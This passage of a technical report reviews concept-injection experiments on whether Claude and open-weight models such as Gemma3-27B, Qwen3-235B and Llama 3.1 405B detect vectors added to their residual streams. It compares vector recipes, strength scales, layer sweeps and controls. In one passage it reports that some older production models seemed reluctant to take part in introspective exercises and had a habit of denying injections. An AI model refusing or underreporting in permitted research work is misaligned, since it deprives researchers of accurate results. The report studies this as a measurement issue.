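# Testing whether open-weight language models of different sizes can detect injected concepts

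## The experiment and its first results in Claude

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. In a concept-injection experiment, researchers add a pattern of numbers that represents a concept, such as bread, to the model's internal state while it runs, then ask the model whether it notices anything. The experiment tests whether a model's statements about its internal state depend on that state. Models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, in which people often describe their thoughts, so a model can convincingly describe an inner life without drawing on its internal state. Because the researchers know which concept they injected, they can check the model's description against it.

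Later studies copy the version of the test by Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) announced his results to general readers on 29 October 2025, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the full account. Other groups have since run the test on open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters (the numbers set during training) so that anyone can run the models and change what happens inside them. In this literature, "size" means the number of parameters, which ranges from about 1 billion to 405 billion in the open-weight models tested.

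### Tokens, layers and the yes–no gap

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token position, it keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a result from the vector and adds it to the vector. Researchers call this vector the residual stream.

A concept vector is a direction in the residual stream that stands for a concept. Lindsey gets his by subtraction. He records the stream just before the model replies to "Tell me about bread", say, and takes away the average over 100 other words. To inject the concept, he adds the vector back during an unrelated conversation:

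h′ = h + s · v

Here h is the residual stream at one layer and one token position, v is the concept vector, and s is the strength of the injection. Every later layer then computes with h′ instead of h, although the input text is unchanged.

After the last layer the model turns the stream into one raw score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It exponentiates the logits and divides each by the total, which gives probabilities. Suppose that only "Yes" and "No" compete for the next token, and write g for the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". Then the probability of "Yes" is e^(logit of Yes) divided by the sum of the two exponentials, and dividing top and bottom by the numerator leaves

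P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

This g is the yes–no gap. At g = 0 the two answers are equally likely, and each added unit multiplies the odds of "Yes" by about 2.7. (Real replies can open with other words, such as "I", and then the formula gives only the split between the two answers.)

The formula matters because a model can respond to an injection without ever reporting it. If a model's gap is −10 when nothing is injected, it answers "Yes" about once in 22,000 tries. An injection that raises the gap to −5 multiplies the odds of "Yes" by roughly 150, but P(yes) is still only 0.7%, and an experimenter who runs 50 trials has about a 70% chance of seeing "No" every time. These figures assume sampling at temperature 1, where the program draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. At temperature 0, the program always picks the most probable token, so the answer stays "No" until the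 gap crosses zero. Some researchers therefore skip the written reply. For example, *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reads the model's answer directly from the logits at the first output position.

The rest of this report distinguishes between base models and instruct models. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text and produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an instruct model, an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. The Claude models that Anthropic offers to the public, which Lindsey calls "production" models, are instruct models.

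### The injected-thoughts test

Lindsey's prompt begins with a message from an interpretability researcher, someone who studies the internals of neural networks. The researcher tells the model that he has access to its network, has found patterns in its activity that correspond to concepts, and can inject these patterns, or "thoughts", into its mind. He says he will do this on half of the trials and use the other half as controls. The assistant's only reply is "Ok." The researcher then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a study of open models, uses the same opening.

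The injection starts at the blank line before the question and continues through the whole reply, so the model processes the researcher's explanation without interference. Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength. He tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers spread evenly through each model, and drew the concepts from a list of 50 words, including dust, origami, secrecy and bread. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the replies. To pass, a reply had to be coherent, claim to notice an injected thought, and name the right concept or a close relative. The claim had to come before the first mention of the concept or at the same time. The introspection rate is the share of injected trials that pass. It is stricter than the detection rate, which counts every claim of detection, whether or not the model names the right concept.

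The grading rules follow from Lindsey's definition of introspective awareness, which has four criteria. Two of these are that the model's description of its state must be accurate and that it must be grounded, meaning that a different state would have produced a different description. A model that describes itself as a transformer may be accurate but ungrounded if it is only repeating what it learned in training. Injection tests grounding directly because the researcher changes the state and checks whether the reply changes too.

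The third criterion, internality, excludes cases where a model works out its state by reading its own output. In one trial, Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" at a late layer. Opus 4.1 began by denying any injected thought, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-denial, and then reversed itself. The grader fails such a reply because the model could have inferred the injection from the word it had already written.

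The last and hardest criterion is metacognitive representation, which requires the model's reply to come from an internal representation of its state, something like "a thought about love". A model pushed toward the word "love" and asked what it is thinking about may answer "love" merely because the push made that word likely. Lindsey therefore asks a yes-or-no question first, since a vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely but has no obvious reason to make "Yes" more likely. The model might still claim a detection because that is the easiest way to bring up the word. So Lindsey tried a variant that invites the model, if it detects nothing, to talk about a concept of its choice, which lets it bring up the word without claiming a detection. Opus 4.1 still detected injections on 18% of 50 trials.

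Lindsey concedes that this evidence is indirect and that he does not demonstrate metacognitive representations. Others doubt that the design could demonstrate them. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a model could tell an injection from ordinary input by a first-order route, for instance by detecting the signature that an intervention leaves in the activations, without representing its own thought as a thought. Zou and colleagues, who adopt Lindsey's four criteria, reply that detecting an internal change does count as introspective access, so long as the report meets the grounding and internality criteria and the change has not simply been turned straight into an answer. They disagree about whether registering an anomaly already amounts to representing one's own state. Researchers can plot detection against parameter count under either reading, so the disagreement need not delay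 work on the question of size.

### What the Claude models did

At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 passed about 20% of injected trials. The best layer was about two thirds of the way through the model, and strengths 2 and 4 worked about equally well. The production models gave no false positives on 100 control trials.

With 50 trials per setting, the 20% detection rate means about ten successes, and the usual 95% interval runs from roughly 11% to 33%. It is also the best result among many settings, which tends to inflate it. The control result is firmer, since zero false positives in 100 trials makes a true rate above 3% unlikely. The effect in the Opus models is therefore very probably real, but its size is uncertain. The control result also shows that the production models default strongly to "No", which an injection has to overcome. The prompt says that half of the trials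 include an injection, so a model that simply went along with it would say yes about half the time.

Most of the time, the model does not detect the injected concept. It usually doesn't report weak injections, and strong ones produce garbled text or replies dominated by the concept. Sometimes the model denies the injection, but the concept still appears in its wording. With "ocean" injected, it once denied having any injected thought and then described the ocean as calm.

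The other seven production models, from Haiku 3 to Sonnet 4, did worse than the two Opus 4 versions, though some of them still passed occasionally. Lindsey suspects that part of the difference arises because some older production models are reluctant to take part in introspective exercises. He therefore also tested "helpful-only" variants, which share a production model's pretraining but went through post-training that aims to minimise refusals and puts less weight on harmlessness and honesty. Some of these variants reported injected thoughts on many control trials, and the helpful-only Opus 4 most often named "apple" or "elephant". But the helpful-only versions of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 claimed correct detections significantly more often than false ones. A production model's low score may therefore reflect a trained habit of denial as much as a missing ability, and the same may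 be true of any open instruct model that never reports an injected thought.

Base models had fairly high false-positive rates, and none achieved a net score above zero. Lindsey concludes that post-training is key to eliciting strong introspective awareness. The net score is the rate of correct identification minus the false-positive rate. An injected trial counts as correct only if the model also names the concept, while any claim of detection on a control trial counts as a false positive. A base model that said yes on 30% of control trials and 50% of injected trials, but almost never named the right concept, would therefore score close to −30 points, even though the injection had clearly changed its answers. Lindsey's result shows that these base models fail his test, but leaves open whether the injection affected their answers.

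Success also depended on the concept. Lindsey injected 50 vectors from each of several categories into Opus 4.1 at strength 2. The model did best on abstract nouns such as "justice", "betrayal" and "tradition", but its success rate was above zero in every category, including famous people, countries, concrete nouns and verbs.

He also injected random vectors, which represent no particular concept. They got no response until he made them as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength that works for concepts, and even then they succeeded on only 9 of 100 trials. Those trials also had an easier test, since a random vector has no correct word for the model to name and a claim of detection must have been enough. Detection evidently depends on more than the size of the disturbance. Negated concept vectors did about as well as ordinary ones at strength 4, but the words the model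 then claimed to notice ("mirror", "Pennsylvania") showed no pattern. The model can apparently detect an injection without being able to identify it.

Lindsey tentatively attributes detection to an anomaly detector that responds when activations deviate from their expected values in that context. A single layer could in principle do this for one fixed baseline, but the real mechanism must be more complex because normal activations vary with the prompt. It may also be sensitive only along certain directions, which would explain why some concepts go unnoticed at injection strengths that are sufficient for detecting others. Models don't encounter injected vectors in training, so the mechanism must have developed for some other purpose.

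The results also depend heavily on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42% of 50 trials, but just 2 of the 50 replies suggested awareness of the concept.

### Capability, and what the Claude results cannot show about size

Lindsey reports that Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, generally show the greatest introspective awareness, which he takes to suggest that introspection benefits from overall improvements in model intelligence. Anthropic went further and said these abilities will likely keep growing more sophisticated. But Lindsey also found that performance does not strongly correlate with capability among the other models, so the apparent trend depends on the lead of Opus 4 and 4.1, two successive versions of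 one model.

Capability also differs from size, because a developer can make a model more capable with better data or better post-training without adding parameters. Lindsey lists his models by release date, which he says largely tracks capability. He gives no parameter counts, and Anthropic does not publish them, so nobody outside the company can plot the Claude scores against size. Even with the counts, the comparison would be weak, because he says that many things differ between one Claude model and the next and that he cannot isolate the cause of a difference in performance.

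Open-weight models allow a better comparison because their parameter counts are public, some families come in several sizes, and researchers can inject at any layer and read any logit. Researchers can therefore test how detection varies with model size, injection layer and concept. They can also test whether a model too small to report an injection in words still shows a weaker sign of it, such as a shift in the yes–no gap. The open-model studies so far disagree on both questions.

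## Building concept vectors and choosing which concepts to inject

Studies disagree partly because research groups compute concept vectors in different ways, multiply them by numbers on different scales and inject different words. Each choice can change a model's detection rate.

### Three ways to compute a vector

Every method for building a concept vector subtracts one set of activations from another. When a model reads "Tell me about bread", its residual stream reflects bread, but also that the text is a request in English and that a reply comes next. Subtracting the activations for similar text about other things removes most of what the texts have in common.

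Lindsey's method, which I will call the word recipe, does this with single words:

v = h(word) − average of h(baseline word) over all the baseline words

Here h(word) is the residual stream at the chosen layer and the last token of the prompt. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* uses the same method with 100 baseline words. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026), which studies two of the largest open-weight models, does the same.

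Suppose a model's stream had only three numbers, with values (3, 1, 2) for "bread", (2, 1, −1) for "jackets" and (0, 3, 1) for "gondolas". The two baseline words average (1, 2, 0), so the bread vector is (3, 1, 2) − (1, 2, 0) = (2, −1, 2). Later, while the model processes the question about injected thoughts, its stream at some token is (0, 4, 3). Injecting bread at strength 4 adds (8, −4, 8) and changes the stream to (8, 0, 11). In Gemma3-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model from Google, the subtraction is the same but the stream has 5,376 numbers.

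The word recipe needs only a word for each new concept, but if the word is ambiguous, so is the vector. Lederman and Mahowald use a list that includes "crane" and "quarters", and the recipe doesn't determine whether the "crane" vector represents the bird or the machine, or whether the "quarters" vector represents coins or lodgings.

Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, use the word recipe for nouns and a sentence recipe for ideas that no single word names:

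v = average of h over sentences that express the concept − average of h over contrasting sentences

One of their concepts is deterministic as opposed to probabilistic algorithms. One set of sentences describes algorithms that always give the same output for the same input, and the other describes algorithms that use randomness. The paper's main text gives 20 sentences per set, and its appendix gives 10. The vector depends on the contrasting sentences as well as the concept. For example, a vector for cooperation built against sentences about competition also points away from competition. This dependence makes it hard to say which word would correctly name the concept, but in their main tests the model only has to identify where or how strongly a concept was injected.

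The last recipe works on pairs of prompts. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, study Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They pair "Please talk about cats" with "Please talk about anything" and add a variety of openings for the assistant's reply. Write dᵢ for the difference between the two activations in pair i. The concept vector is then the principal component of the pairs, which is the direction u of length 1 that makes this sum as large as possible:

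(u · d₁)² + (u · d₂)² + … + (u · dₙ)²

When the differences are similar, their principal component points in almost the same direction as their average. When they vary, the largest ones dominate because the calculation squares them. For the four differences (2, 0), (2, 1), (2, −1) and (0, 6), the average is (1.5, 1.5), but the principal component is (0, 1), the direction of the last difference. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so the researcher has to choose the one that points toward the concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues check their vectors by adding them while the model writes freely. With the cat vector added, the model starts to talk about cats unprompted. This check confirms that a vector represents its concept, but not that the model can detect it.

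### What "strength 4" means

The size of an injection depends on the strength and on the length of the vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The bread vector (2, −1, 2) has length 3, so strength 4 pushes the stream by 12. That is the raw scale. Some researchers first divide the vector by its own length:

h′ = h + s · v / ‖v‖

Strength 4 then means a push of exactly 4, and the stream (0, 4, 3) becomes roughly (2.7, 2.7, 5.7) instead of (8, 0, 11). It is also possible to tie the push to the length of the stream itself:

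h′ = h + s · ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The stream here has length 5, so a strength of 4 would push it by 20 and overwhelm it. A fraction such as 0.4, which pushes it by 2, would be a sensible setting.

The open-model studies use the raw and unit-length scales, and their strengths look more comparable than they are.

| Study | Model | What the strength multiplies | Strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma3-27B | Raw vector, average length 4,664 | 1 to 8, mostly 4 |
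| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | Raw vector | 3.5 to 6 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | Raw vector | 3 to 11, mainly 7 to 10 |
| Hahami and colleagues | Llama 1B to 8B, Gemma-4 2B to 26B | Vector of length 1 | 1 to 250 |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Principal component, at 22 layers at once | 20 |

At strength 4, the average push in Gemma3-27B is 4 × 4,664, or about 18,700. Under the formula that Hahami and colleagues use, strength 4 is a push of 4. Their paper doesn't give the length of the stream, so a reader can't tell how the two compare. The streams of their models may be much shorter than Gemma's, so their injections weren't necessarily thousands of times weaker. The two scales are easy to confuse, because one of their experiments on an 8-billion-parameter Llama (Meta's family of open models) uses strengths from 1 to 5, which look like Lindsey's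 1 to 8.

Two models can also need different injection strengths even when the concept vectors are built the same way and strength is measured on the same scale. Lederman and Mahowald inject raw word vectors into both Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen detects injections at strengths of 3.5 to 6. Llama's detection rate stays below 25% at strengths of 3 to 6, even at its best layer, so they base their main Llama results on strengths of 7 to 10. Had they tested both models only at strength 4, the larger one would have seemed almost unable to detect injections. The reason could simply be that Llama's concept vectors are shorter relative to its residual stream.

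Scaling the injection strength by the length of the stream would remove this source of error, because a given strength would then cause the same relative disturbance in every model and at every layer. The comparison might still be unfair, because one model may tolerate a given relative disturbance better than another, but it would be better than comparing raw strengths.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues inject vectors at 22 consecutive layers. If their vectors have the usual length of 1, each layer adds a vector of length 20, and the total could reach 440 if all 22 pointed the same way. No injection strength at a single layer is equivalent to this.

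Within one model, raw scaling also gives some concepts a bigger push than others. The lengths of Gemma's concept vectors have a standard deviation of 982, so at strength 4 a concept one standard deviation below average gets a push of about 14,700, and a concept one standard deviation above average gets about 22,600. But longer vectors were detected slightly less often (a rank correlation of −0.15), so vector length can't explain the large differences between concepts that the same study found.

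### Which concepts Gemma3-27B detects

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* measures how often Gemma3-27B detects each of 500 injected concepts, Lindsey's 50 words plus 450 more from 20 categories. It injects each concept 100 times at layer 37 of 62 and strength 4, the combination with the highest introspection rate, and uses GPT-4.1-mini to judge the replies. Gemma3-27B gave no false positives on control trials.

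The average detection rate was 38.2%, but few concepts were close to it. Gemma detected 55 of the 500 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63 others. It detected trees 97% of the time, chocolate 99% and garlic 100%, but never detected monuments, silk or mirrors. These gaps are too large to be due to chance, since a concept with no detections in 100 trials very probably has a true rate below 4%. The ranking of concepts also stayed much the same when the researchers changed the trial number in the prompt (an average rank correlation of 0.88).

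A vector can score zero and still affect the model's reply. When "irony" was injected, the model denied having an injected thought, then compared itself to a character in a philosophical joke. Such replies resemble Claude's denials in which the injected concept appears in the wording.

The researchers then divided the concepts into 242 that Gemma detected at least 32% of the time and 258 that it detected less often. They chose 32% because, of the thresholds they tried, it made the concept vectors of the two groups easiest to tell apart. A linear classifier given only a concept's vector put the concept in the right group 75.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

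So the vector alone contains a good deal of information about whether the model will notice it. The researchers fitted a ridge regression, which predicts a concept's detection rate from a weighted sum of its vector's 5,376 entries and penalises large weights. On concepts left out of the fitting, the predictions accounted for 44.4% of the variance in detection rates. A weighted sum could probably do better with more data, since 500 concepts are few for fitting 5,376 weights. But the same kind of regression accounted for 62.4% when it used the activity of features in later layers instead of the vector. Detection therefore seems to depend partly on steps after the injection that a weighted sum of the vector's entries can't capture.

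### Why one direction toward "yes" is not enough

A sceptic might say that some concept vectors just happen to push Gemma toward answering "Yes". Gemma would then seem to detect trees because the trees vector has this effect, and miss monuments because the monuments vector doesn't.

The researchers tested this with a swap. They subtracted the average vector of the 258 poorly detected concepts from the average of the 242 well-detected ones and scaled the result to length 1. Call this direction d. Any concept vector splits into a part along d and a remainder r:

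v = (v · d) d + r

If d were (1, 0, 0), the bread vector (2, −1, 2) would split into (2, 0, 0) along d and a remainder of (0, −1, 2). Replacing the part along d with another concept's, say (−1, 0, 0), gives (−1, −1, 2), which differs from the bread vector only along d. The opposite swap keeps bread's part along d and takes the remainder from the other concept.

Detection depended on both a concept vector's component along d and its remainder. Well-detected concepts fell from 66.1% to 39.0% when they received the component along d of a poorly detected concept, and to 44.4% when they received its remainder. Poorly detected concepts rose from 8.8% to 34.2% with the component along d of a well-detected concept, and to 32.8% with its remainder. Each swap closed roughly 40% to 50% of the 57-point gap between the groups. If d accounted for the whole gap, swapping the components along d would have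 exchanged the two groups' detection rates, and swapping the remainders would have changed nothing.

Some other single direction could still explain the whole difference in detection, since d is only one way to separate the groups. The researchers therefore repeated the swap with the direction that best predicted detection in the ridge regression, which did worse than d. Swapping the part along that direction lowered the well-detected group's detection rate only from 65.3% to 49.6%, while swapping the remainder lowered it to 31.6%.

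Another of their experiments is evidence against the idea that detection depends on a single yes-like direction. They injected the difference between two concept vectors, A − B, and then its opposite, B − A. If detection depended on a single direction, one vector would push toward "Yes" and the other toward "No", so at most one could cause a detection. But both caused detection in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of well-detected concepts, compared with 3.2% of 1,000 pairs of poorly detected concepts. A mechanism that responds to a disturbance in either direction along certain lines would produce this pattern. Lindsey's finding that negated vectors work about as well as ordinary ones at strength 4 also suggests such a mechanism.

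The sceptic is still partly right, because some of the detections probably come from concepts that happen to make Gemma more assertive. When the researchers pushed Gemma along d on ordinary prompts, its replies became more enthusiastic and assertive and less cautious. The direction also promotes words such as "facts" and "knowledge" over "confused" and "ambiguous". An assertive model is more likely to claim that it has noticed something.

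### Abstract and concrete concepts

Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns, while Gemma appears to do better on concrete ones. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* charts average detection for its 20 categories and describes the most-detected concepts as concrete, distinctive and rich in sensory detail, such as garlic, thunderstorms and scorpions. The concepts Gemma never detects include irony, karma and skepticism, but also plain household nouns like pillows. The same pattern appears along direction d, where prompts about concrete objects averaged +2,661 and prompts about abstract concepts averaged −2,777. Concepts that measure higher along d tend to be detected more often.

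Lederman and Mahowald chose 821 common nouns to cover a range of concreteness, but their main results average over all of them. The ten most-detected concepts for each model, which they listed for a different control, hint at how concreteness affects detection. Llama's ten include personality, privilege, balance, coincidence, success and competition, and only one plainly concrete noun, forest. Qwen's include effect, situation and reaction. Because the full list of 821 leans toward concrete words, this pattern looks more like Claude's than Gemma's. The evidence is weak, partly because it covers only 20 words. At many layers, injection also made these models claim that some other model had been injected, so a word could rank high because it makes the model say yes to that sort of question.

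The evidence for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B concerns naming the injected concept, not detecting it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected nine concepts and had the model pick the injected one from a numbered list. In their best prompting condition, it picked correctly 99.9% of the time for programming, 89% for death and 86% for truth. It never picked correctly for cats or bread, the only two concrete objects among the nine. Gemma, by contrast, detects bread in 91% of trials.

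Hahami and colleagues have the most evenly split concept set, with 500 nouns and 500 abstract contrasts for each of six models. They report that the overall patterns agree across the two sets. But they built the noun vectors with the word recipe and the abstract ones with the sentence recipe, so a difference between recipes and a difference between concrete and abstract concepts could mask each other. The noun set is also not purely concrete, since they expanded it from Lindsey's 50 words, which include peace, sadness and secrecy. They also tested whether a model could say where an injection occurred or which of two was stronger, and these abilities may depend less on the concept than noticing an injection does.

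The advantage for abstract concepts may be specific to Claude or to larger models, or it may result from how Lindsey scored his categories, which required the model to name the concept as well as detect it. I would therefore not treat it as a general property of models that detect injections. Distinguishing these explanations would require building vectors for the same concepts with one recipe and testing them on several models.

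### Random vectors as a control

If a model detects an injection only because it notices a large disturbance in its residual stream, a random vector should work as well as a concept vector of the same length. Opus 4.1 responded to random vectors only at four times the strength that worked for concepts, and then rarely. In an open model, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that random Gaussian noise of the same length as their concept vectors barely changed the probability of "Yes". Concept vectors raised it from 0.8% to 39.9% when the prompt described the injection correctly and included a document on how a model could access its earlier internal states.

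Hahami and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama to identify which of ten sentences had received a random noise vector, then tested it on concept vectors. It chose correctly 14.9% of the time, compared with 60.6% for a copy trained on concept vectors and 10% for guessing. Training on noise did little to help the model detect concepts, which suggests that noise and concept vectors affect the residual stream in different ways. The experiment doesn't show whether a model without this training can detect noise.

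The noise control rules out less than it seems to, because a random vector's length is spread over every dimension, leaving very little along any particular direction. In Gemma, a random vector as long as the average concept vector would typically have a component of about 64 along d, which is 4,664 divided by the square root of 5,376. The line along which concept vectors vary most nearly coincides with d and accounts for 18.4% of their variance, so their typical component along it is roughly 2,000. A noise vector of the same length therefore pushes about 30 times less along the direction most closely tied to detection. A model could ignore noise because noise has little length along the few directions the model responds to, rather than because the model recognises that noise has no meaning. A stricter control would draw random vectors with the same spread along each direction as real concept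 vectors.

### Short and hand-picked lists

Because some concepts are much easier to detect than others, a model's average score depends on which ones a researcher injects. In the Gemma results, the well-detected half of the concepts averaged 66.1% and the other half 8.8%, so the standard deviation across concepts must be at least about 29 points. By a rough estimate, the average for 50 concepts drawn at random from those 500 would be within about 8 points of the true average 95% of the time. With nine concepts the margin grows to about 19 points, so the same model could score 20% or 57% depending on the draw. Reducing this error requires more concepts rather than more trials per concept.

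Choosing concepts by hand can work less well than choosing them at random. If Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had picked nine household objects and animals instead of including themes like death and truth, their identification score might have been close to zero.

Using the same list for every model helps when comparing them, and several groups use Lindsey's 50 words partly for that reason. The comparison is still not neutral, because different concepts work best in different models. The ten best concepts for Qwen3-235B and the ten best for Llama 3.1 405B have no word in common, and none of the twenty is on Lindsey's list.

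A concept list can also inflate a model's score if it includes words close to the model's usual wrong guess. When Qwen3-235B names the wrong concept, it usually says "apple". Lederman and Mahowald included fruit, banana, cherry and lemon among their 821 concepts and instructed their grader to accept anything in the same semantic neighbourhood as the injected word, so "apple" would count as correct for those four. Four words in 821 change the results little, but in a list of 50 that leaned toward food, the same guess could be mistaken for an ability to identify the injected concept.

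## Choosing the injection layer and strength

Researchers must choose the layer at which to inject a concept vector and the strength of the injection. These choices can matter as much as the choice of model. When Lederman and Mahowald injected concepts into Qwen3-235B, the model reported 53.9% of injections at layer 30 and 3.6% at layer 80. Nobody can yet predict the right layer and strength for a new model, so each group searches for them. The search method affects the score the group reports.

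### Why the useful range of strengths is narrow

A weak injection usually goes unreported, and a strong one disturbs everything else the later layers compute until the text breaks down. The injection must therefore be strong enough to change the answer but weak enough to leave the text readable.

Write C for the share of injected trials that produce a coherent reply, and D for the share of those coherent replies that report an injection. Then

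detections as a share of all injections = C × D

As strength rises, D tends to climb and C falls. Suppose a weak injection gives C = 98% and D = 10%, a medium one gives 70% and 50%, and a strong one gives 10% and 80%. The products C × D are about 10%, 35% and 8%, so the medium strength is the best of the three, even though the strong one has the highest D.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* shows the rising part of this curve in Gemma3-27B, which detected 10.8% of injections at strength 2 and 38.2% at strength 4 at layer 37. Llama 3.1 405B shows the falling part. It lost almost all coherence at strength 11, and Lederman and Mahowald's main results for it stop at strength 10.

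The range of workable strengths differs between models, even those with the same number of layers. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues repeated their experiment on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, which both have 80 layers, they injected at layers 26 to 53 in both but used strength 2.5 for one and 10 for the other. Modifying a model can also shift the range. Researchers studying Gemma3-27B removed the direction in its residual stream that drives refusals. The altered model lost coherence at higher strengths, so they compared the two versions at strength 2 instead of 4.

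The right strength also depends on the layer. The norms of the residual stream and the concept vectors both change across layers, so a raw strength of 4 perturbs the residual stream by a different relative amount at layer 20 than at layer 60. A researcher who fixes the strength before searching for the best layer may only find the layer that suits that strength. Most groups therefore vary both together.

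### Running a sweep

In a sweep, researchers choose a set of layers and a set of strengths and test every combination, or cell. They compute separate concept vectors for each layer from its activations. In each cell, they inject the concepts, ask the detection question and grade the replies. Trials without an injection don't depend on layer or strength, so one set of controls can serve the whole sweep.

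Because each vector is injected at the layer it came from, a sweep across layers can't distinguish two possible reasons for a layer's success, as Lindsey points out. The layer may represent the concepts clearly, or later layers may be good at processing the disturbance. Injecting vectors from one layer at a different one would help separate these explanations, though the vectors might fit the new layer badly.

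Testing the same layer numbers in models of different depth covers different parts of each model. Layer 30 is 32% of the way through Qwen3-235B (94 layers) but only 24% of the way through Llama 405B (126 layers). *Introspection or entropy?*, a LessWrong post about 14 open-weight models from five families, instead chooses layers by relative depth. It tests each model at seven positions, roughly 14%, 28%, 43%, 57%, 71%, 86% and 100% of the way through, and at five strengths from 3.5 to 6.0.

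That grid also has weaknesses. At 100% depth no layers remain to process the injection, so it can only make some output words more likely than others, and a "Yes" there can't come from later layers detecting it. The grid uses the same strengths for every model, and if they are on the raw scale, they are below the 7 to 10 that Llama 405B needed.

### The sweep on Qwen3-235B and Llama 405B

Lederman and Mahowald ran the largest sweep so far on very large open models. Using Lindsey's prompt, they injected 821 nouns into Qwen and Llama at layers from 20 to 90, in steps of five. They used strengths of 3.5 to 6 for Qwen and 7 to 10 for Llama, including a strength only if at least 5% of replies stayed coherent at every layer and detection reached at least 25% at the best layer. When the true detection rate is near 50%, testing 821 concepts at each combination of layer and strength gives a margin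 of error of about 3 points either way, compared with about 14 points for 50 trials.

Claude 3 Haiku labelled each reply as coherent, garbled, off-topic, hallucinating or denying that the model can introspect. Lederman and Mahowald compute detection rates by layer from only the coherent replies and the denials, which they also count as coherent.

Both models detected far more injections at early layers than at late ones. Qwen's detection rate fell from 53.9% at layer 30 (32% depth) to 3.6% at layer 80 (85% depth). Llama's fell from 31.7% at layer 30 (24% depth) to 4.3% at layer 70 (56% depth). Neither model claimed an injection on any control trial (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

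Those controls show that the early-layer detection rates are not ordinary false positives, but they can't show the same for the late layers. With no false positives in 30 trials, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 9.5%, and with none in 50 it could be 5.8%. The late-layer rates, 3.6% for Qwen and 4.3% for Llama, fall below those limits, so they could be entirely false positives. A few hundred more controls would settle this with little effort, since they require no injection. Further tests by Lederman and Mahowald show a bias toward "yes" at some layers when an injection is present, which is a problem for the early-layer rates that no number of controls without injection can solve.

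The sweep used the same numbered layers for both models, so it covers Qwen from 21% to 96% of its depth but Llama only from 16% to 71%.

In a further experiment on Qwen, the injection was active only while the model read the prompt, not while it replied. Detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the injected concept much less often when the injection was at layers 50 to 90. At layers 20 to 40 there was no significant difference. Late injections evidently help a model name the concept partly by continuing to influence its word choice while it writes. A researcher who scores naming as well as detection may therefore prefer a late layer for a reason that has little to do with whether the model notices the injection.

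### What a rate over coherent replies leaves out

Excluding garbled replies makes sense for some purposes, since they don't show whether the model noticed anything. But the result is D, the detection rate among coherent replies, rather than C × D, the rate among all injections, and D alone can make a damaging setting look good. For example, if 90% of 821 replies at one layer are coherent and 30% of those report an injection, there are 222 detections, or 27% of all injections. If only 10% are coherent at another layer but half of those report an injection, there are 41 detections, or 5%. Ranking by D would still put the second layer higher.

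Lederman and Mahowald's conditions allow cases nearly as extreme, since a strength qualified for the Llama analysis if as few as 5% of replies were coherent at the worst layer. In a cell at that limit, the detection rate would rest on about 41 replies. Many replies can be incoherent at good layers too. Their closer study of Qwen at layer 35 and strength 6 covers 2,915 coherent trials. Five trials on each of 821 concepts would make 4,105, which suggests that about 29% of the replies were incoherent.

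The missing replies are also not a random sample. Concepts that have longer vectors or disturb the model more are likely to drop out first as strength rises. The remaining concepts may therefore differ between layers where injection does more damage and layers where it does less, which may explain part of the change along a layer curve.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* instead uses a judge that answers "NO" for any incoherent reply, so its detection rate is C × D. This prevents garbled replies from raising the rate, but it counts a reply that breaks down after a correct "Yes" as a miss. Its 38.2% for Gemma is therefore not directly comparable with the 53.9% that Lederman and Mahowald report for Qwen. If only 71% of Qwen's replies at layer 30 were coherent, as may have been the case at layer 35, Qwen's rate over all injections would be about 38%, and the difference between the models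 would disappear. Papers could avoid this problem by reporting both C and D for every cell.

### Gemma3-27B detects best in the middle and names best near the end

In Gemma3-27B, detection also depends on the injection layer, but it peaks at the middle layers and falls off on both sides. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* measures this across the model's 62 layers. It separately measures forced identification, in which the experimenter writes into the reply that the model has detected a thought, and the model only has to say what the thought is about. Forced identification keeps improving toward the late layers.

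A model can easily name a concept injected near its last layer, where the vector acts almost directly on the choice of words. Detection needs more processing between the injection and the answer. To find where this processing happens, the Gemma researchers tested the MLPs, the parts of each layer that transform each token position separately. They replaced the output of one MLP at a time with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing the MLP at layer 45, 73% of the way through the model, had the largest effect for injections at both layer 29 and layer 37. With the injection at layer 37, it cut detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. An injection after layer 45 would miss this MLP, which helps explain why Gemma has difficulty detecting late injections.

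The researchers chose layer 37 by its introspection rate, which favours a compromise between a layer good for detection and a later one good for naming. If they had chosen by detection alone, they might have picked a different layer. The concepts Gemma detects more often are also the ones it names more often, but only when they are injected at middle-to-late layers.

| Model | Injection layer | Relative depth | Detection rate | Replies counted |
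|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 30 of 94 | 32% | 53.9% | Coherent only |
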